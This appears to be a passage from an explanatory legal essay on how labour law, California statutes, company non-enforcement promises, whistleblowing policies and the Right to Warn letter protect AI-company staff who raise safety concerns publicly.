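Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to act together to improve their pay and working conditions, even if they have no union. They can take complaints about pay and conditions to the press, so Section 7 can override a non-disparagement clause when employees speak to journalists, which whistleblower law usually can't do.

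The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, applied it to severance agreements in *McLaren Macomb* in February 2023. A Michigan hospital had permanently laid off 11 workers during the pandemic and offered them severance pay if they promised not to disparage the hospital and to keep the agreement confidential. The Board ruled that offering those terms was unlawful, even if the hospital never enforced them, because they made the money conditional on giving up Section 7 rights. The Board also abandoned two decisions from 2020 that had been more lenient towards employers.

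The ruling is less secure than it was. In September 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the result against the hospital, but declined to say whether the Board had been right to abandon its earlier approach. In February 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, the Board's acting general counsel withdrew a memo containing a broad interpretation of the ruling. This didn't overturn the ruling, and the Board does not appear to have overturned it since. A Board with a majority of Trump's appointees may well narrow it when a suitable case arrives.

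The Act excludes independent contractors and supervisors, including people with real authority to hire, discipline or direct others. It also excludes managers who help make company policy. These exclusions could leave many senior safety staff without the Act's protection. Korbak, for instance, co-authored OpenAI's safety strategy, so the company might argue that he was a manager even if he supervised nobody.

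Model safety may also fall outside "working conditions". In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), nurses had phoned a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The Board held that the Act didn't protect the call because the nurses were worried about the residents, not their own working conditions. A researcher worried that a nerve agent might kill strangers is in much the same position.

Employees can lawfully be fired for criticising their company's product, even during a labour dispute. In the late 1940s, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes without mentioning their dispute with the company. The station fired them, and in 1953 the Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Act didn't protect such disloyalty. To be protected, AI staff who publicly called their company's model unsafe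 would have to show a clear link between that criticism and their own working conditions.

Safety concerns sometimes overlap with complaints about working conditions, which the National Labor Relations Act can protect. If testers say release deadlines force them to work through the night and miss dangerous results, they are complaining about their hours as well as the model. OpenAI employees who jointly protested against the October dismissals, or asked for clear rules on what could get them fired, would have an even stronger claim to protection. The Act doesn't let employees reveal trade secrets when they raise these complaints. They would normally have six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, which can order reinstatement and back pay but can't impose fines.

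### Laws on harassment agreements

American legislators have restricted secrecy agreements most firmly in cases of sexual harassment and assault. The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 stops employers from enforcing non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses in these disputes if the employee signed the clause before the dispute arose. The Act does not protect a researcher who warns about an AI model.

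Under California's Silenced No More Act, in force since January 2022, an exit agreement can't stop a departing employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. These include harassment, discrimination and "any other conduct" she reasonably believes is unlawful. The law doesn't limit whom she may tell. If a company broke SB 53 by lying about a catastrophic risk, a former employee could argue that the Act lets her tell the press despite her exit agreement. The company would answer that the legislature meant to address mistreatment of workers, and that a false statement to the public isn't an act "in the workplace". She couldn't make the same argument about a dangerous model that the company had released legally.

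### What staff can say in public

An employee can usually avoid a confidentiality problem by relying on public documents. She can compare a company's published safety policy with its published test results and point out any test it promised but did not report, or say what evidence would change her mind. She can also explain general risks from AI if her examples come from public research.

A former employee needs to take more care when giving opinions about her own experience. KFGO, a North Dakota radio station, reported that a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI wrote a New York Times essay about her "deep reservations" over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She was concerned that adverts could be used to manipulate users, and she could explain this without describing unreleased plans.

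A few added words can turn an opinion into a disclosure. Suppose the researcher with the nerve-agent result writes, "I left because I think the company's published policy gives managers too much freedom to release a model that fails a weapons test." That is an opinion about a public document, but if she adds, "as they did in October," she has disclosed the result. Hints can disclose information too. If she urges reporters to ask what happened in the October nerve-agent test, she has revealed that the test took place.

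A former employee should also be careful about secrets that have already leaked. If a newspaper cites anonymous sources to report that a model failed a test, a former member of the testing team who confirms the story gives readers new information, and the company can argue that she has broken her confidentiality agreement. She can instead discuss what the report would mean if it were true.

California law partly protects staff who speak about policy. Employers there may not control their employees' political activities, so an engineer who publicly supports an AI safety bill has an argument against being fired for it. The protection is less certain if she mostly attacks her employer, and it gives her no right to reveal secrets in support of the bill.

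If a company sues over public criticism in a California court, the speaker can ask the judge to dismiss a weak case early and make the company pay her legal fees. This rule covers contract claims as well as defamation. But a company with a valid non-disparagement agreement may be able to show that its case isn't weak, and she may have trouble using the rule in private arbitration.

Staff who work with outside evaluators should get written permission that names the organisation, the subjects they may discuss and the channels they may use. If Korbak had such a document and followed it, OpenAI would have had to explain why it objected to conduct it had approved. An employee who can't get permission to share a dangerous result can still disclose it to a protected recipient, such as California's attorney general, and limit her public comments to what is already public.

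## What company promises not to enforce are worth

A company can make much of this caution unnecessary by giving up its right to enforce a clause. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all announced some version of this since 2024, but only some of their statements would clearly bind them in court.

### What OpenAI gave up in May 2024

On 23 May 2024, six days after the first Vox report, OpenAI wrote to its former staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes its main promise, that OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the person had signed the exit agreement. The promise covers cancelling units but not excluding someone from the next share sale, which OpenAI had threatened to do to a former employee who hired a lawyer.

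OpenAI also said it would release former staff from their non-disparagement clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg reported that the release covered a majority of former staff, but the number left out is not public. Executives are more likely than junior engineers to have had the power to negotiate a mutual clause, so the exception may cover some of the best-informed critics. OpenAI didn't need the exception, because it could have let these people criticise the company while still keeping its own promise to them.

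Former staff compared their emails in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* and found that the wording varied. One email said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Another released its recipient only from the bans on criticism and solicitation, so that person still had to keep the company's secrets and, on a literal reading, could not disclose the exit agreement itself.

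A person who left OpenAI when it was still a non-profit wanted to announce that the company had released them from their agreement, but noticed that doing so would reveal the agreement. They asked HR for permission and got it. Others may not have thought to ask, which could partly explain why so few people publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's promise that summer not to enforce its old agreements against people with safety concerns covered fewer subjects than OpenAI's release. It didn't clearly protect a former employee who criticised the company's military contracts or its treatment of staff. It also described safety concerns as "feedback" that the company welcomed, so a nervous reader might wonder whether it covered concerns raised in a newspaper article or only those emailed to management.

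Anthropic was less strict about secrecy, since it let everyone who had signed an agreement say so. In a follow-up comment, McCandlish said the company would keep honouring its own obligations, including those in mutual agreements.

Google has conceded the least. Its executive's message and its statement to the Washington Post concern people who have left, so neither covers British staff who still work at DeepMind. Accounts of what it promised also differ. Breese reports that Google will not enforce the clause against former staff, while The A.V. Club reports that it doesn't plan to. The first version would be much more reassuring to a former employee facing a legal threat.

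### When a promise binds the company

The safest document for a former employee is a signed release that names the clause the company is giving up. In California, a written release can end an obligation even if the employee gives nothing in return. The OpenAI emails "releasing" people probably meet that standard. One recipient, who had moved to METR, was less sure, because the original agreement required both sides to sign any change. OpenAI would struggle to use that requirement against someone after telling her in writing that she was free. An email stating only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement is weaker, because the company could later decide to enforce it.

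English law is stricter. A company that gives up a contractual right without getting anything in return normally has to do so by deed, a formal document with special signing requirements. An executive's message to staff is unlikely to count as a deed.

Without a release, a speaker can turn to promissory estoppel, a rule that lets a court hold someone to a promise because another person relied on it. American courts ask whether the company should have expected people to act on the promise, whether the speaker did, and whether it would be unjust to let the company break it. English courts apply a similar rule, mainly as a defence. In both countries, the promise must be clear.

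The best-known English example is the *High Trees* case of 1947. A landlord had agreed to halve the rent on a London block of flats when the war left many of them empty. The judge allowed the landlord to charge the full rent again once the flats had filled up, but said it could not have claimed the other half of the rent for the war years.

Suppose a former DeepMind researcher relies on the executive's message and publishes an article criticising Google in January, and Google withdraws the promise in March. On the reasoning in *High Trees*, Google probably can't sue her over that article, but it might be able to sue over one she publishes in April. She would also have to show that the promise was meant for people like her, which is easier if she received the message at work than if she left in 2024 and read about it in a newspaper.

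A company's published policy can bind it too, but usually only while the policy lasts. In 2000 the California Supreme Court let Pacific Bell abandon a written policy of reassigning managers whose jobs it cut. The policy had no end date, and the court held that an employer could end such a policy after a reasonable time if it gave reasonable notice and didn't take away benefits employees had already earned. By the same logic, an AI company could later rewrite its whistleblowing policy, but it would have trouble punishing someone for a report that the old version allowed.

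Sarah Wynn-Williams says she relied on Meta's public statements when she decided to speak. She may eventually persuade a court that those statements bind the company, but they did not prevent the arbitration.

### What the whistleblowing policies add

OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January (OpenAI, 2026), is broader than California's SB 53 in one important respect. Staff can report any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers, third parties or society, with no minimum number of deaths. They may take a concern to an outside authority, such as Congress or the California attorney general's hotline, without telling OpenAI first. If a tester tells the attorney general that a model that breaks no law could help kill 20 people, SB 53 may not protect her, but OpenAI has promised in writing not to retaliate.

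The promise doesn't cover disclosures to journalists. The policy lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct and asks staff to report misconduct, so it encourages colleagues to report a researcher who talks to a reporter. An appendix for the European Union acknowledges that the law there sometimes protects public disclosure, and it extends protection to former employees where EU law requires it. The main policy covers only people who currently work for OpenAI or provide services to it. It doesn't specify what staff may tell an outside evaluator, which was one of the disputed points when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers nine months later.

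OpenAI staff can report concerns internally through an anonymous hotline run by the company's own compliance team. OpenAI says it introduced the hotline in April 2024, shortly before the scandal over its exit papers. Under its policy, the company promises to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days. The policy sets no deadline for safety concerns and does not count handling one as a formal investigation. The compliance team can pass a concern to the board's safety committee, but it can also conclude that the right people have already made the decision, in which case a researcher who disagrees with them may get no further.

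Even so, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had assessed the 2024 version with outside experts and sent OpenAI its criticisms. The praise carries some weight because AIWI is not an ally of OpenAI. Its founder, Karl Koch, publicly attacked the October dismissals.

Most of OpenAI's competitors have been less open. In a November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, xAI and Anthropic said they had whistleblowing policies but kept them private. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) also records that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, declined to answer. Anthropic has since published its policy, and AIWI noted at the time that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published theirs only in fragments or not at all.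 AIWI also says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their employer's policy, so promises made in it are unlikely to reassure them.

### The four requests in the Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees, 11 of whom had worked at OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a list of commitments they wanted from their industry. They asked companies to end non-disparagement clauses and to let staff publish confidential information about risks if the proper channels had failed. They accepted that staff should try those channels first once adequate ones existed.

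Their requests depend on a distinction between trade secrets and other confidential information. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the signatories, defines trade secrets narrowly, as information that could help a competitor copy a system. Under that definition, the mere fact of the nerve-agent result would not be a trade secret.

The table compares the requests with what three companies have publicly promised.

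| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism about risks, and no penalty through vested equity | Mostly met; mutual clauses remain | Mostly met, partly through a promise not to enforce old agreements | Partly met for former staff; old contracts keep the ban |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met; the anonymous line is internal | Partly met; it has an anonymous line for breaches of its safety policy | No published evidence |
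| Freedom to raise concerns in public if trade secrets stay protected | Not met | Not clearly met | Not met for staff bound by the old clause |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential risk information after other channels fail | Not met, except where EU law requires it | No known promise | No known promise |

Meta and xAI have published too little to compare. The companies have done most on the first request, which is the easiest for them to grant because they have little to gain from suing a safety researcher. No company is known to have agreed to the fourth, which would require it to tolerate a leak.

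Legislators deserve some of the credit for progress on the second request, because a company can't withdraw SB 53's anonymous internal channel or the EU AI Office's reporting tool by changing its policy.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). None of the commitments he describes covers what staff may disclose.

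The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor could be a useful new person for staff to raise concerns with, provided the company told staff in writing that they could speak freely to the auditor.

### Has publicity already solved the problem?

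Publicity has led AI companies to change their practices. Within a week of the first Vox report, OpenAI abandoned a practice that dated from at least 2017, and Anthropic lifted the secrecy of its agreements after one forum post. The companies may also be competing over their policies, and Drew, in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, thinks their example could put pressure on others. No AI developer is publicly known to have sued a former researcher for criticising its safety record. Transformer wondered in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* how much of OpenAI's policy was public relations, but a company that made a promise for the sake of its image has the same reason to keep it.

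A promise not to enforce weakens the deterrent to speaking out, even if the company can revoke it. In the earlier invented example, a researcher with $2 million in equity faced an expected loss of $105,000 if there was a 30 per cent chance that the company would act against her. If the promise cut that chance to 3 per cent and nothing else changed, her expected loss would fall to $10,500.

But the 3 per cent is an average over all kinds of criticism. A company is most likely to regret its promise when a former employee says something that could lose it a major customer or a share sale, and a serious safety warning could do that.

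Publicity has also mainly changed the contracts that leaked, and staff at other companies have gained very little from it. Google must have known about the OpenAI scandal in 2024, yet British DeepMind staff were still protesting against a lifetime clause almost two and a half years later.

Six of the 13 people behind the Right to Warn letter signed anonymously, including two former OpenAI employees, although OpenAI had sent its release message 12 days earlier. They may have feared for their careers more than for their equity. The former employee at METR wrote that financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They put more weight on confidentiality agreements, companies' informal power to make life harder for a critic's colleagues or collaborators, and researchers' wish to seem neutral. A company can't remove those pressures by giving up a non-disparagement clause.

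The same person liked another researcher's proposal that companies mark certain public commitments, such as a promise to stop development at a dangerous level of capability, and let employees anonymously attach corrections that everyone can read. Employees could then warn the public that the company was breaking a commitment without first finding a journalist. No leading developer is known to have tried this.

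Google could at least settle the question of its old contracts with a single deed, because English law allows a company to bind itself to a whole group of people this way without renegotiating with each one. It could still sue over leaked secrets and over false statements that damaged its reputation. If Google really will never enforce the clause against people who have left, it would give up almost nothing by signing, and its former staff have good reason to wonder why it hasn't.
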